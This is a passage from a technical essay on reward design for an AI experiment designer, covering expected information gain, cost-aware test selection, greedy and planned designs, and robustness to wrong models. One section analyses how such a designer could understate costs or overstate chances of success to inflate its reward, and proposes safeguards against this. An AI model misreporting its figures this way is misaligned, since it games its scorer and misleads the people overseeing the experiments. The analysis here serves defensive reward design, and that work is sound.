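The theorem requires the possible values of θ to form a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges). For any two values, some test must be able to tell them apart, and the probabilities of the results must vary smoothly with θ. Given θ, the results must be independent of one another. Costs must have an upper limit, and expected costs must have a positive lower limit and vary continuously near the true value. A cost may depend on θ only through the result of the test, which is no restriction if the laboratory can observe its costs. The conclusion holds for almost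 every true value, but only locally, because a little probability may remain on distant rival values.

Kujala works through an example in which an experimenter looks for the faintest stimulus a person can detect, and the person takes four times as long to answer when they detect nothing. If both responses took equally long, the best stimulus would be one the person detects half the time. With the delay included, the ratio rule selects stimuli the person detects about two times in three and reaches the same accuracy in 10% less time. Adapting to the answers matters far more in this example than accounting for the delay. With thresholds anywhere from 0 to 100, a plan that spaces its stimuli evenly in advance needs at least 25 times as many trials as the adaptive one when response time is ignored.

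The theorem supports the ratio rule when an AI test designer makes a long series of measurements of some quantity, but gives no guarantee when the designer can run only three tests of a yes-or-no hypothesis. The theorem also assumes a positive minimum cost, which excludes the nearly free, nearly worthless tests that the ratio rule overrates.

### When gain per cost fails

Researchers have studied the weaknesses of such ratios most closely in Bayesian optimisation, which seeks the best option, such as the strongest alloy, while evaluating as few candidates as possible. The usual way to account for cost is to divide each candidate's expected improvement over the best so far by its cost, then choose the candidate with the highest result. According to Xie and colleagues, Astudillo and others proved that this rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because it spends too much on cheap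 candidates of little value. Xie and colleagues also find it odd that when all candidates cost the same, the rule makes the same choices whether each costs a ten-thousandth of a unit or a million units. The rule still often works well in practice, and it is the standard cost-aware choice in BoTorch, a widely used software library.

Their alternative comes from an economic puzzle called Pandora's Box. A player faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a known fee for opening it. The player can open as many as they like, one at a time, and then keeps the best prize found. The economist Martin Weitzman found the optimal strategy. For each box, calculate the *Gittins index* g, which is the prize already in hand at which opening the box would just stop being worthwhile:

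expected improvement over g = cost of opening

The player opens the box with the highest index and stops when the best prize so far is at least as high as every remaining index.

Suppose one box certainly holds 2 coins and costs 0.01 coins to open, while another costs 10 coins and has an even chance of holding 100 coins or nothing. The expected improvement per coin spent is 200 for the first box and 5 for the second, but their indices are 1.99 and 80. A player with exactly 10 coins who follows the ratio opens the first box, can no longer afford the second, and ends up with a prize of 2. A player who follows the index opens the second box, where the expected prize is 50.

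Weitzman's proof requires the prizes to be independent. In most real searches they are not (similar alloys, for example, have similar strengths), so Xie and colleagues recalculate the index from the updated model after each evaluation. Following the index is then no longer guaranteed to be optimal. In their experiments, the index matched or beat the strongest competitors on most problems of medium difficulty and roughly matched them on very easy and very hard ones.

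These results are about finding a best option and do not carry over directly to learning. A player in Pandora's Box keeps only one prize, whereas information from several tests accumulates. Tests of the same hypothesis also give overlapping information, so Weitzman's independence assumption does not hold.

However, choosing tests by gain per unit of cost can also leave most of a learning budget unspent. If a laboratory has 12 units and can choose only between C and a trivial test costing 0.01 units, the ratio rule picks the trivial test and leaves too little money for C. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms for Experimental Design* (Horel, Ioannidis and Muthukrishnan, 2013) describes a simple safeguard: an algorithm builds a set of experiments by gain per cost, compares it with the single most informative experiment, and keeps whichever is better. When the aim is to fit a linear model with normally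 distributed noise, this guarantees at least about an eighth of the information that the best affordable set would provide, and more elaborate versions guarantee 63%.

### Looking further ahead than one test

So far each rule has scored one test at a time. This *greedy* or *myopic* choice can lead to a worse plan, even when the only options are B and C. At 0.04 bits per unit, the difference rule picks C for a net reward of 0.379, after which another run of either test would add less information than its cost in bits. But if the errors of repeated runs are independent, two runs of B yield 0.611 bits for 4 units, or 0.451 after cost, and four runs yield 0.832 bits, or 0.512 after cost. A developer who lets the designer submit a series of tests as one proposal would therefore get a better plan from the same rule. If both runs of B used the same contaminated stock, however, their errors would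 coincide and the second run would add little.

Golovin and Krause (2010) show in *Adaptive Submodularity* that greedy choice is nearly as good as planning ahead when the expected benefit of a test never grows as other results come in and no test is expected to do harm. Under these conditions, a greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected benefit of the best policy with the same number of tests. If the aim is to reach a set level of benefit at the lowest expected cost, the greedy policy's expected cost exceeds the minimum by at most a squared logarithmic factor. The guarantees also cover tests with different costs and equipment that may not work. In one example, a planner installs a network of sensors one at a time and chooses each new location based on which earlier sensors turned out to be broken.

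Without the condition, Golovin and Krause prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, these problems can be extremely hard even to approximate. A test designer can easily run into a case where the condition fails. Suppose the laboratory measures the enzyme with a dye that changes brightness when the reaction slows, but the dye is equally likely to become brighter or dimmer. Measuring the compound with this dye reveals nothing about the hypothesis on its own, and neither does calibrating the dye on a known blocker, but doing both settles the question. A designer whose reward is the one-step gain about the hypothesis earns zero for whichever test it runs first, so it has no incentive to run either.

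The scorer could include the dye's behaviour among its unknowns, and the designer would then earn one bit for calibration. But the designer could also earn rewards for learning facts about dyes that no test of the compound will use.

When tests have no noise, ruling out as much of the remaining probability as possible satisfies Golovin and Krause's condition. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) shows that with noisy tests, greedy choice can perform poorly whether it maximises information about the answer or the decision-theoretic value of information. Valuing tests by the decisions they improve, instead of in bits, therefore does not fix the short-sightedness of greedy choice. The paper proposes drawing a weighted line between every two explanations that call for different answers, then choosing the tests expected to cut the most weight. This criterion has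 a performance guarantee relative to the best sequential policy. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) shows that when the noise persists, even running every available test may not cut all the lines, so it uses a modified objective that allows for some remaining error.

The alternative is to plan ahead explicitly. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, built a planner called COPEx that simulates possible results of the next test and works out which tests would follow each result. It runs the first test of the best plan, then plans again. One experiment simulated people comparing pairs of baskets of goods. Large changes from one pair to the next can confuse people, so the cost of each question was the number of goods that changed from the previous pair, and the session ended when the budget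 ran out. The table gives the average estimated information gain over 100 runs.

| Method | Budget of 100 | Budget of 150 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPEx, current test only | 5.26 | 6.12 | 10 |
| COPEx, one test ahead | 7.03 | 7.47 | 19 |
| COPEx, three tests ahead | 6.36 | 6.94 | 29 |
| RL-BOED (trained in advance) | 4.93 | 4.98 | 0.002 |
| ALINE (trained in advance) | 4.46 | 5.70 | 0.07 |

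Looking one test ahead raised the gain by 34% with the smaller budget and 22% with the larger one. Looking three ahead did worse than looking one ahead, though the 95% intervals overlap. Guo and colleagues suggest that COPEx relies on a neural network to approximate the updated beliefs, and that the network's errors build up over a longer plan.

The last two methods matter most for a designer that learns through reinforcement. Both are policies trained in advance to choose informative tests, and neither planned around the budget in this experiment. Guo and colleagues note that such policies generally cannot adapt to new costs or limits without retraining or additional optimisation. A designer trained at one price per unit could have the same problem in a laboratory with different equipment.

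In another set of simulations, Guo and colleagues had the planner learn the shape of a function while different measurements cost different amounts. They divided the expected information by one plus a multiple of the cost. Like the fixed overhead described earlier, the added one keeps a nearly free measurement from having an enormous ratio. They then set a fixed budget and scored measurements by the model's uncertainty about the result. Planning further ahead clearly reduced the error when the budget covered about 10 measurements, but choosing one measurement at a time did just as well when it covered about 20, because the budget then affected only the last few choices. All of these results come from simulations, and COPEx assumes that its model of the world is correct.

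A developer can also use reinforcement learning for the planning. In the bachelor's thesis *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning*, Asano (2022) trained an agent to find three hidden sound sources by moving a microphone. The agent received a reward at the end of each episode, based on a lower bound on the total information gained. It could move at most 3 units of distance per step and 50 per episode, but distance within those limits did not reduce its reward. The agent outscored an earlier method in both of the thesis's comparisons on this task, but by 1.8 in one and 0.7 in the other, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Because the reward covered the whole episode, it could in principle credit an early move that became useful only later, which a one-step reward would miss.

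### Who declares the cost and the chance of success

All of these rules need each test's cost and chance of success. The designer often knows more about both than the scorer does, and it can misstate them just as it could misstate a test's error rates.

How much a designer can gain by understating a cost depends on the rule. Under the difference rule at 0.04 bits per unit, declaring that test C costs 2 units instead of 12 raises its reward from 0.379 to 0.779. Declaring that it is free raises the reward to 0.859, which is the maximum. The ratio rule has no maximum, because dividing the declared cost by 100 multiplies the reward by 100. Under a budget gate of 10 units, the designer only needs to declare a cost of 10 for the test to pass.

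Overstating the chance of success increases the reward even more for test D. If the designer declares a 95% chance instead of 5%, the expected gain rises from 0.05 bits to 0.95 bits, which is higher than test C's.

Horel and colleagues study a related problem, in which an experimenter with a fixed budget pays people to take part in an experiment and those people may lie about what taking part costs them. Choosing people by how much information they offer per unit of declared cost, with the safeguard described earlier, gives some of them a reason to lie. Horel and colleagues replace this with a procedure that pays each chosen person the highest cost they could have declared and still been chosen. A person's declaration then affects whether they take part but not how much they receive, so they can gain almost nothing by lying.

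With this protection, their procedure guarantees only about a thirteenth of the best achievable information, apart from a small error term. They prove that no fully truthful procedure within the budget can guarantee half. These are worst-case figures, so typical results may be much better.

A paid participant has an incentive to overstate a cost because the experimenter reimburses it, whereas an AI designer has an incentive to understate a cost because the designer's reward falls as the cost rises. Horel and colleagues also assume that participants cannot falsify their characteristics or measurements, so their procedure does not address a designer that exaggerates the chance of success.

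A developer might encourage honest forecasts by penalising bad ones. A common penalty is the squared difference between the declared probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the run completes and 0 if it fails. On its own, this penalty rewards honest forecasts. But if the designer also earns the declared probability times one bit, its best declaration for test D is 55%, because up to that point a higher declaration adds more reward than expected penalty. A heavier penalty would reduce the exaggeration but not eliminate it.

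A simpler reward leaves out the designer's figures. The developer can give the designer the expected gain of a working test only if the test produces a result, and deduct what the laboratory spent. For test D, the designer would then receive one bit in 5% of attempts and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.05 bits before cost, whatever chance it declared. The reward still does not depend on whether the hypothesis passed or failed. Because it depends on whether the run counts as complete, someone other than the designer should decide that, for example from the instrument's own records.

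Measuring cost and feasibility directly requires the laboratory to attempt the tests, which may be too expensive during training, when a designer can produce thousands of proposals. The scorer then needs independent estimates. Zhao and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answer different kinds of questions about hotels, and used the data to estimate what each kind costs. A laboratory can take chemical prices from a catalogue and, if it has run similar tests before, estimate failure rates from its logs. The estimates will be least reliable for new kinds of experiment, where the designer has the most room to exploit an error.

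## What is lost when no one is paid to refute

An information reward depends on the scorer's beliefs, so it can be inaccurate even when the designer honestly reports every cost and chance of success. A scorer that is confident in a false hypothesis will set a low reward for the tests that could refute it.

### When the scorer is confident and wrong

Suppose the scorer now assigns a 99% probability to the hypothesis that the compound blocks the enzyme. Test B, which 10% of blockers and 80% of other compounds fail, then has an EIG of 0.019 bits, down from 0.397 at even odds. The test costs 2 units, or 0.08 bits at the price used earlier, so the designer would lose 0.06 bits by proposing it. The test's EIG falls below its cost once the probability passes about 95.6%.

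If the compound is not a blocker, a designer working for a refutation reward would collect 0.80 points on average from the same test. Paying for realised information gain would restore little of this. A failure lowers the probability from 99% to 92.5%, which leaves the scorer less sure, so by the entropy measure the designer loses 0.30 bits for finding the error. Statisticians often measure the gain instead by how far beliefs have moved, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (the sum of posterior × log₂(posterior/prior) over the hypotheses). This is never negative, and before the test it has the same expected value as the fall in entropy. A failure is worth 0.13 bits by this measure, and a designer could expect to cover the test's cost only if it gave the hypothesis less than a 27% chance.

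Let p be the scorer's probability for the hypothesis, as before, and q the designer's own. A designer with a refutation reward expects to earn

q·a + (1 − q)·b

which grows with the designer's doubts as long as a false hypothesis is likelier to fail. The EIG does not depend on q. A refutation reward therefore pays a designer who is right when the scorer is wrong, and an information reward does not. This is the main thing a developer gives up by switching.

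Statisticians know a version of this problem from experiments that one person designs and another analyses. Overstall and McGree (2019), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, separate the "fitted model", used to interpret the results, from the "designer model", used to forecast them. Etzioni and Kadane (1993) had let only the priors differ, but Overstall and McGree also let the outcome models differ. They show that two measures of success, the entropy of the final beliefs and *self-information*, are interchangeable under a single model but not under two. Self-information is based on the probability that the final beliefs give to the true answer.

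Test B shows how much they can differ. The table assumes a scorer that gives the hypothesis a 99% probability and a designer that is certain, correctly, that it is false.

| Measure of gain (bits) | After a failure | After a pass | Average the designer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | −0.303 | 0.058 | −0.231 |
| Movement of beliefs | 0.127 | 0.006 | 0.103 |
| Rise in log probability of the truth | 2.902 | −2.159 | 1.890 |

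All three average 0.019 bits under the scorer's own beliefs. Overstall and McGree describe the choice between entropy and self-information as a trade-off between variance and bias, since entropy depends only on how precise the final beliefs are, while self-information also depends on whether they are close to the truth.

The last row looks like the reward a developer would want, but the scorer can give it only if it knows the truth or accepts the designer's forecast. Human experimenters can accept the forecast when they trust the designer model. A scorer that accepted an AI designer's forecast would give the highest reward to a designer that claimed to be certain that every hypothesis was false. Where a later experiment settles the question, the scorer could reward the early failure then.

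The best defence of the information reward is that a scorer's 99% confidence in a hypothesis may well be justified. If the scorer is well calibrated, 99 out of 100 such hypotheses are true, and running test B on all of them would produce about ten false refutations and fewer than one real one. A designer that knows no more than the scorer does nothing useful by running them. If it does know more, it can show the scorer its evidence, and if that brings the hypothesis back to even odds, test B's expected information gain is again 0.397 bits. But the scorer must be able to check the evidence and turn it into a probability, so this does not help a designer that has a sound suspicion but cannot say what it is based on.

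### Rivals missing from the list

Chemists can check for the clumps in the earlier example by repeating the test with a little detergent, which breaks them up, to see whether the slowdown disappears. Suppose the scorer lists only two hypotheses, that the compound binds to the enzyme's active site and that it binds somewhere else on the enzyme. Under either one, the slowdown has a 90% chance of persisting with detergent. The detergent test then has an EIG of zero, even if the compound actually forms clumps and the slowdown would disappear 80% of the time.

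Running the test anyway would not help the scorer. A failure had the same 10% chance under both hypotheses, so the posterior equals the prior. Ten failures in a row would have one chance in ten billion under either hypothesis, but the scorer would still rate the two as equally likely. Bayes's theorem only compares the listed hypotheses with one another, so it doesn't test whether any of them is true. Under a reward for refutation, the designer would have earned credit for each of the ten failures.

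Rainforth and colleagues describe the general problem similarly. Bayesian methods capture uncertainty within a model but not about whether the model is correct, so an adaptive designer can get stuck repeating similar experiments. Their extreme example is fitting a straight line, where the EIG is highest at the two ends of the range, whatever the prior. The designer then never measures the middle, where the data would reveal a curve.

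Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* that when the noise is a fixed, known amount, the best sequence of measurements for a linear model does not depend on the results. An experimenter could write down the entire sequence before starting, and no result, however surprising, would change it.

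One defence of the information reward is that a refuter also needs some idea of what might be wrong. If it believed the same list of hypotheses, it would expect only 0.10 points for the detergent test and could earn far more from an unfair one. The scorer can also check the list as a whole by tracking the probability of the results so far under its hypotheses and flagging the list when this falls too low. Three failures with detergent would have a probability of one in a thousand under either hypothesis. This check is worth having, and Sloman and colleagues recommend using existing tests for misspecification. But it can work only on results that somebody has collected, and the information reward gave the designer no reason to run the detergent tests.

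### Rare errors, side issues and weak rivals

Expected information gain (EIG) is an average, so an unlikely error contributes little to it, however serious. Suppose the scorer is 99.9% sure that a drug is safe, and a perfect test would show for certain whether it is. The test's EIG is 0.011 bits, which at 0.04 bits per unit justifies spending about 0.3 units. If wrongly calling the drug safe would lose 100,000 units, the expected loss from skipping the test is 100 units.

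Rewarding refutations does not solve this problem. The expected refutation reward for the same test is 0.001 points. A test of an even-odds hypothesis would earn 500 times as much under a refutation reward but only 88 times as much under an information reward, so the information reward gives designers less reason to neglect the rare error. Neither reward accounts for the size of the stakes, which the value of information, described earlier, includes.

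A designer can also earn information rewards for facts that nobody needs. If the scorer also tracks the instrument's background reading and assigns equal probability to 16 values, a calibration that reveals the value earns 4 bits, against 0.859 for test C. The standard answer is to reward only information about a chosen target. Rainforth and colleagues note that a developer can define an EIG for almost any quantity of interest and treat the others as "nuisance parameters", which are needed in the model but left out of the reward. If the hypothesis is the only target, the calibration earns nothing by itself, even if a later test depends on it, as with the dye in the earlier example.

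The problem is worse when the proposer also supplies the rival hypotheses. Suppose it pairs its hypothesis that the compound blocks the enzyme with a weak rival, that the compound speeds the reaction up. The rival would fail test B 99% of the time. At even odds, the EIG of test B rises from 0.397 to 0.719 bits. Neither agent has a reason to object to the weak rival, because the designer earns more for a cheap test and the proposer's hypothesis will probably survive it.

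A scorer that sets the priors itself can limit the damage. If it gives the weak rival a 1% chance, the EIG of test B drops to 0.031 bits. But the scorer can only lower the priors of the rivals it receives, so a proposer that leaves out the serious ones recreates the problem of the missing clumps.

### What simulations with wrong models found

Several teams have measured how much a wrong model harms information-seeking designs. All of them used simulations, where the researcher knows the truth and can give the designer a model that excludes it.

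Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements each, in which the true relationship was a quadratic curve. When the designer's model allowed for a quadratic or a cubic, choosing measurements by EIG reduced the prediction error faster than choosing them at random, though both methods ended at the same error. When the model allowed only a straight line, measurements chosen by EIG led to worse predictions across the range than random ones did. The further the best straight line was from the truth, the greater the excess error.

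They found the same pattern in simulated choices between gambles. The designer assumed that people maximise expected utility, while the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, a more accurate description of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Across 100 questions drawn from a pool of 200 gambles, the adaptive questions led to worse predictions than random questions.

In the straight-line case, Sloman and colleagues removed the excess error by setting the noise standard deviation in the model to ten times its true value. Adaptive measurements then did almost exactly as well as random ones in the long run. When the researchers repeated the simulation with the original choice of measurements and the noisier model, the improvement was nearly the same, so it came almost entirely from drawing weaker conclusions from the data rather than from choosing better tests. A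 scorer can therefore get some protection by changing only the outcome model, though it will learn more slowly if the original model was right.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, break the prediction error into parts. Let f* be the true curve, f̄ the best curve the model can produce, and f̂ the curve it has learned. At each point,

(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

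The first term on the right is the error built into the model, which no data can remove. The second comes from having limited data. The third raises the total when the two errors point the same way and lowers it when they point in opposite directions. EIG does not account for the first or the third.

Tang and colleagues therefore multiply the EIG by two factors. One gives more weight to measurements that resemble the cases the model will later predict, and the other to measurements likely to offset the model's built-in error. In three simulated tasks (fitting a curve, locating the source of a signal and timing blood samples after a dose of a drug), when the model was wrong, measurements chosen this way led to better predictions than those chosen by EIG alone or at random.

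Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change the updating rule as well as the choice of tests. They replace the likelihood in Bayes's theorem with a loss function that can give less weight to readings that look contaminated, and compute the expected gain using the new rule. In one example, a designer had to find two hidden objects from signal readings, some of them corrupted. The new method found both objects, but plain EIG did not. When the model was correct, though, it did worse than plain EIG on the drug-timing task because it learned too slowly from good data.

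Barlas and colleagues also tried Tang and colleagues' method. It did so badly on drug timing with a wrong model that they left it off their chart, although Tang and colleagues had found it the best method on their own version of that task. The results may conflict because the two teams made the model wrong in different ways. Tang and colleagues define misspecification by the shape of the curve, whereas Barlas and colleagues study outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. A designer that is robust to one kind of error may not be robust to another, and a laboratory does not know in advance which kind its model has.

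These studies measure how good predictions or estimates are over a series of tests, not how often a false hypothesis goes unrefuted. They are therefore more relevant to the missing rival hypotheses than to the overconfident scorer.

### Taking the gain at its worst

A developer who distrusts the scorer's prior could compute the EIG for a range of priors and pay the designer the lowest value. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, illustrate this with a doctor who has two blood tests for a disease. The first almost never misses a case but gives a false alarm in half of healthy patients. The second is wrong about 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. If the patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, both tests have an EIG of 0.31 bits. At 40%, the first test's EIG is 0.28 and the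 second's is 0.30. At 60%, they are 0.32 and 0.30. A cautious doctor who is unsure of the prior should choose the second test, because its lowest EIG is higher.

For realistic models, Go and Isaac consider every prior within a fixed Kullback–Leibler distance of the original. They replace the exact worst case with an approximation that is quick to compute from the simulations already needed to estimate EIG. In effect, the approximation gives more weight to the hypotheses under which the test would be least informative. In a simulated task about consumer preferences, the best experiment by this measure differed from the best by plain EIG. Go and Isaac treat the outcome model as certain, and say that there will seldom be a definite way to choose the distance in advance.

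This remedy makes matters worse when the scorer is overconfident. At a 99% prior, nearly all of test B's 0.019 bits come from the 1% chance that the hypothesis is false, in which case the average gain is 1.89 bits. If the hypothesis is true, the average gain is 0.0004 bits, and the worst-case rule gives that outcome more weight. Over priors from 90% to 99%, test B's lowest EIG is still 0.019 bits, and its highest is 0.163. Basing the reward on the highest value would get the test run. Go and Isaac also define such a "risk-loving" version, but they use it to correct estimates that are too low, not to encourage tests of confident beliefs.

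*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) extends the worst case to the outcome model, using a game where the experimenter chooses a test and an adversary, "nature", chooses how the world behaves. If nature can choose anything, it makes the results independent of the hypotheses, and every test has a worst-case gain of zero. The paper therefore limits how far nature can depart from the experimenter's model. The solution depends on a number α between 0 and 1, where 1 means full trust in the model and gives the ordinary EIG.

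In the worst case, the right update multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to the power α. A failure in test B is normally eight times as probable if the hypothesis is false, so it lowers the hypothesis's probability from 50% to 11%. With α at 0.5, the factor of eight becomes its square root, about 2.8, and the probability falls only to 26%.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tried this on two problems, with 10,000 simulated experiments for each. One was fitting a straight line to data with more extreme values than the model predicted. The other was an A/B test, which divides users between two versions of a product to estimate each one's success rate. The A/B test results varied more than the model allowed for. The table gives the typical error of the final estimates.

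| Trust in the model (α) | Line, random design | Line, chosen design | A/B test, random design | A/B test, chosen design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary EIG) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.256 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

The robust method reduced the error by a third in the A/B test but by only 4% for the line, where ordinary EIG already chose good measurements. Some of the improvement again comes from cautious updating, because the error also falls when the designs are random.

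A designer can achieve a lower average error without running a more searching test. In another A/B comparison with 100 users, ordinary EIG assigned 41 to the first group, while the robust rule with α at 0.147 or less assigned none. The robust rule produced more accurate estimates overall, but a trial with one empty group provides no direct evidence on which version is better.

The formula also shows why an adversarial model of nature is a poor substitute for an adversarial tester. A refuter looks for tests that could surprise the scorer, while a worst-case design protects the scorer against tests that yield less information than expected. When α is close to 1, the robust gain is roughly the EIG minus a penalty proportional to how much the gain varies across outcomes, and an unlikely refutation makes it vary a great deal. With α at 0.9, the penalty lowers test B's gain by about 7% at even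 odds and about 14% when the scorer is 99% confident.

### Reserving probability and capping confidence

A more direct remedy for missing rivals is to reserve some probability for "none of the above". Suppose the scorer reserves 5% and, for lack of better information, assumes that any test would fail half the time if an unlisted hypothesis were true. The detergent test then has an EIG of 0.034 bits instead of zero. Three failures in a row would raise the reserve from 5% to 87%, revealing that the list is wrong. For the test's expected gain to cover a cost of 0.08 bits, however, the reserve would have to be about 14%.

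An unlisted hypothesis makes no particular predictions, and a scorer that gives it even odds on everything will reward silly tests. One example is checking that a sealed tube of water is still there in the morning, which has a 99.9% chance of passing under every listed hypothesis. If 5% of the probability is reserved for an unlisted hypothesis, this test's EIG is 0.113 bits, over three times that of the detergent test, so someone has to judge which surprises are worth looking for.

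Overstall and McGree offer a more disciplined version, in which a flexible model forecasts the results and a simpler one analyses them. For example, the flexible model might give every combination of treatments its own average result, while the simple one fits a line. In one of their examples, the simple model left out part of the process, and the resulting designs fell between ordinary Bayesian designs and designs that spread the measurements across the whole range. Spreading the measurements gives some chance of detecting a curve that no listed model describes.

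Capping the scorer's confidence deals with the other problem. If the probability used to calculate the reward is capped at 95%, test B always has an EIG of at least 0.089 bits for a favoured hypothesis, just enough to cover its cost. But the designer can then collect that amount indefinitely. Twenty runs of test B would earn 1.8 bits on a question that began with at most one bit of uncertainty. The developer could avoid this by applying the cap only to kinds of test that nobody has yet run on the hypothesis.

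The simulations described above did not include a probability reserve or a cap, so only arithmetic supports them. The closest method with experimental support is Sloman and colleagues' inflated noise, which also keeps the scorer from becoming sure too quickly. That method worked mainly by making the conclusions less certain, so it gives little reason to expect that a cap would lead a designer to better tests.

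### Testing against the closest rival

Atkinson and Fedorov (1975), in *The Design of Experiments for Discriminating Between Two Rival Models*, deal with weak rivals by designing the experiment to test against the strongest version of the rival model. They assume one model is true and choose the experiment in which the other model fits worst when its parameters are set to fit as well as possible.

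A scorer could apply the same idea to a list by comparing the hypothesis with each rival separately, at even odds, and using the lowest of the resulting EIGs as the designer's reward. Suppose the rivals are a compound that does nothing and one that forms clumps. Test B has an EIG of 0.690 bits against the first and zero against the second, so its reward would be zero. The detergent test has EIGs of 0.690 and 0.397 bits, so its reward would be 0.397. The proposer could no longer raise the reward by adding a weak rival, because adding an entry to a list cannot raise its minimum.

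The proposer could still leave out a strong rival hypothesis. It could also add one that no affordable test can separate from its own, which would reduce every reward to zero and leave its hypothesis untested. The scorer would have to exclude such rivals, along with any that have a negligible prior.

Designing tests against a close rival is an established statistical method, but rewarding an AI designer for doing so goes beyond it. Tang and colleagues did test a related mechanism. Their method trains a second predictor to fit all the data so far while disagreeing with the main one, and favours measurements where the two differ. In the curve-fitting task, this worked about as well as giving the designer the best curve its model could produce. The designer can therefore build its own rivals, so it depends less on the proposer's list.

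### A share of the budget for an opponent

None of these changes rewards a designer for knowing something the scorer does not. To keep that incentive, a laboratory could spend most of its budget on tests chosen for their expected information gain and reserve a fixed share for an opponent paid only for valid refutations.

"Valid" has to exclude unfair tests and chance failures. To exclude unfair tests, the laboratory can run the opponent's test on a compound already known to block the enzyme. Test A would be rejected because even a known blocker would fail at a millionth of the proper dose. To exclude chance failures, the laboratory can require repeated failures. If 1% of the scorer's favoured hypotheses are false, only about 7% of single failures in test B are real refutations. Requiring three failures in a row raises this to 84%, provided that the errors are independent.

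Suppose the opponent earns one point for three failures in a row, loses 0.04 points per unit of cost, and stops at the first pass. If it shares the scorer's 99% confidence in a hypothesis, it can expect to lose about 0.08 points by attacking it. It can expect to gain only if it thinks the hypothesis has less than about a 78% chance of being true. The reward therefore encourages the opponent to attack hypotheses that it doubts but the scorer trusts.

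The laboratory's value for money depends on how good those doubts are. An opponent that picked targets at random from the scorer's 99% hypotheses would spend about 440 units for each false one it exposed. An opponent whose targets were false half the time would spend about 14. With a share of 20 units, the first would probably find nothing, and the second would find one or two errors. A developer could start with a small share and increase it only if the opponent's record justified the expense.

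Such an opponent would also need some freedom over what counts as a rival. If it had to choose from the proposer's list, it could not suggest the detergent test on the ground that the compound might form clumps. The known-blocker check does not require the opponent to name an alternative at all, only to find a test that real blockers pass and this compound fails. (Opponents trained on regret, which earn nothing for a task that no one can do, apply a similar safeguard.)

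Sloman and colleagues recommend something close to this when they advise experimenters to add "exploratory" trials to an adaptive series. Their simulations compared only fully adaptive series with fully random ones, so they do not show what share of exploratory trials would be best. But random tests can be better than adaptive ones when the model is wrong and worse when it is right, which is an argument for using some of each. Random tests are also easy to choose and hard to rig, and in Cang's search for a hidden peak they would have done better than either AI agent. To justify its share of the testing, an opponent would have to expose more errors per unit of cost than random tests do.

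## Language models trained to ask informative questions

In the examples so far, the scorer could compute the expected information gain exactly. This is harder when there are hundreds of hypotheses and a language model can propose any test it is able to put into words. Several teams have studied the problem with Twenty Questions, a game where one player thinks of something, such as an animal, and the other tries to identify it with at most twenty yes-or-no questions. Each animal is a hypothesis, each question a test and each answer a result. Some teams used expected information gain to pick a model's next question during the game, and others used it as the reward for training the model that asks.

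### Turning an average into a reward

The EIG of a test t is also the average of

log [p(y | h, t) / p(y | t)]

over the hypotheses h and the results y. The top of the fraction is the probability of the result under one hypothesis. The bottom is its overall probability, itself an average over all the hypotheses, which is why the standard method needs a second batch of simulations for each result. In a series of tests, the scorer must also update its probabilities after each result and start again.

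Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, build on Deep Adaptive Design, a method that Adam Foster and colleagues published in 2021 to move this work into training. It trains a *policy*, a function that takes the results so far and returns the next test, on complete simulated series. For each series, it picks a true hypothesis h₀, simulates the results, and draws L rivals from the prior. The policy's score is

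log [(L + 1) · p(results | h₀) / Σ p(results | hₗ)]

where the sum covers h₀ and all the rivals. On average, this score never exceeds the total EIG of the series, and it approaches that total as L grows.

At even odds, test B has an EIG of 0.397 bits. With one rival drawn at random, the average score is only 0.199 bits, because half the time the rival is the same as the true hypothesis and no result can separate them. With three rivals, the average is 0.302 bits. Both averages understate the gain, whereas the basic simulation method described earlier overstates it on average. Understating the gain is safer in a reward because, if the outcome model is right, a designer cannot raise its average reward above the true gain by choosing tests that exploit errors in the estimate.

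In 2022, Tom Blau and colleagues split this score into a reward for each test:

r = log [p(y | h₀, t) / p(y | earlier results, t)]

The denominator now combines the predictions of h₀ and its rivals, weighted by how well each hypothesis fits the earlier results. A test gets a high reward when its result was much more likely under the true hypothesis than under this mixture. The rewards for a series of tests add up to its Deep Adaptive Design score, so the policy gets feedback after every test, not just at the end.

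When a test has only a few possible results, the scorer can go through all of them instead of simulating them. As Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) note in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, the mean squared error then falls in inverse proportion to the number of sampled hypotheses. Eight times the sampling cuts the error to an eighth, compared with a quarter at best when the results are simulated. Yes-or-no questions suit this shortcut, which is one reason researchers like the game.

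### Picking each question by calculation

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) computes the EIG during the game without changing the model's weights. At each turn, the model lists possible solutions and checks each one against the answers so far. The program drops those that conflict and gives the rest equal probabilities. The model then proposes questions and supplies the probability of each answer under each remaining solution, and the program asks the question with the highest EIG. On average, this raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model to ask informative questions.

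The table gives the success rates for GPT-4o, one of the models tested, with 100 targets of each kind. The standard errors are at most 5 percentage points.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 45% | 45% | 34% |
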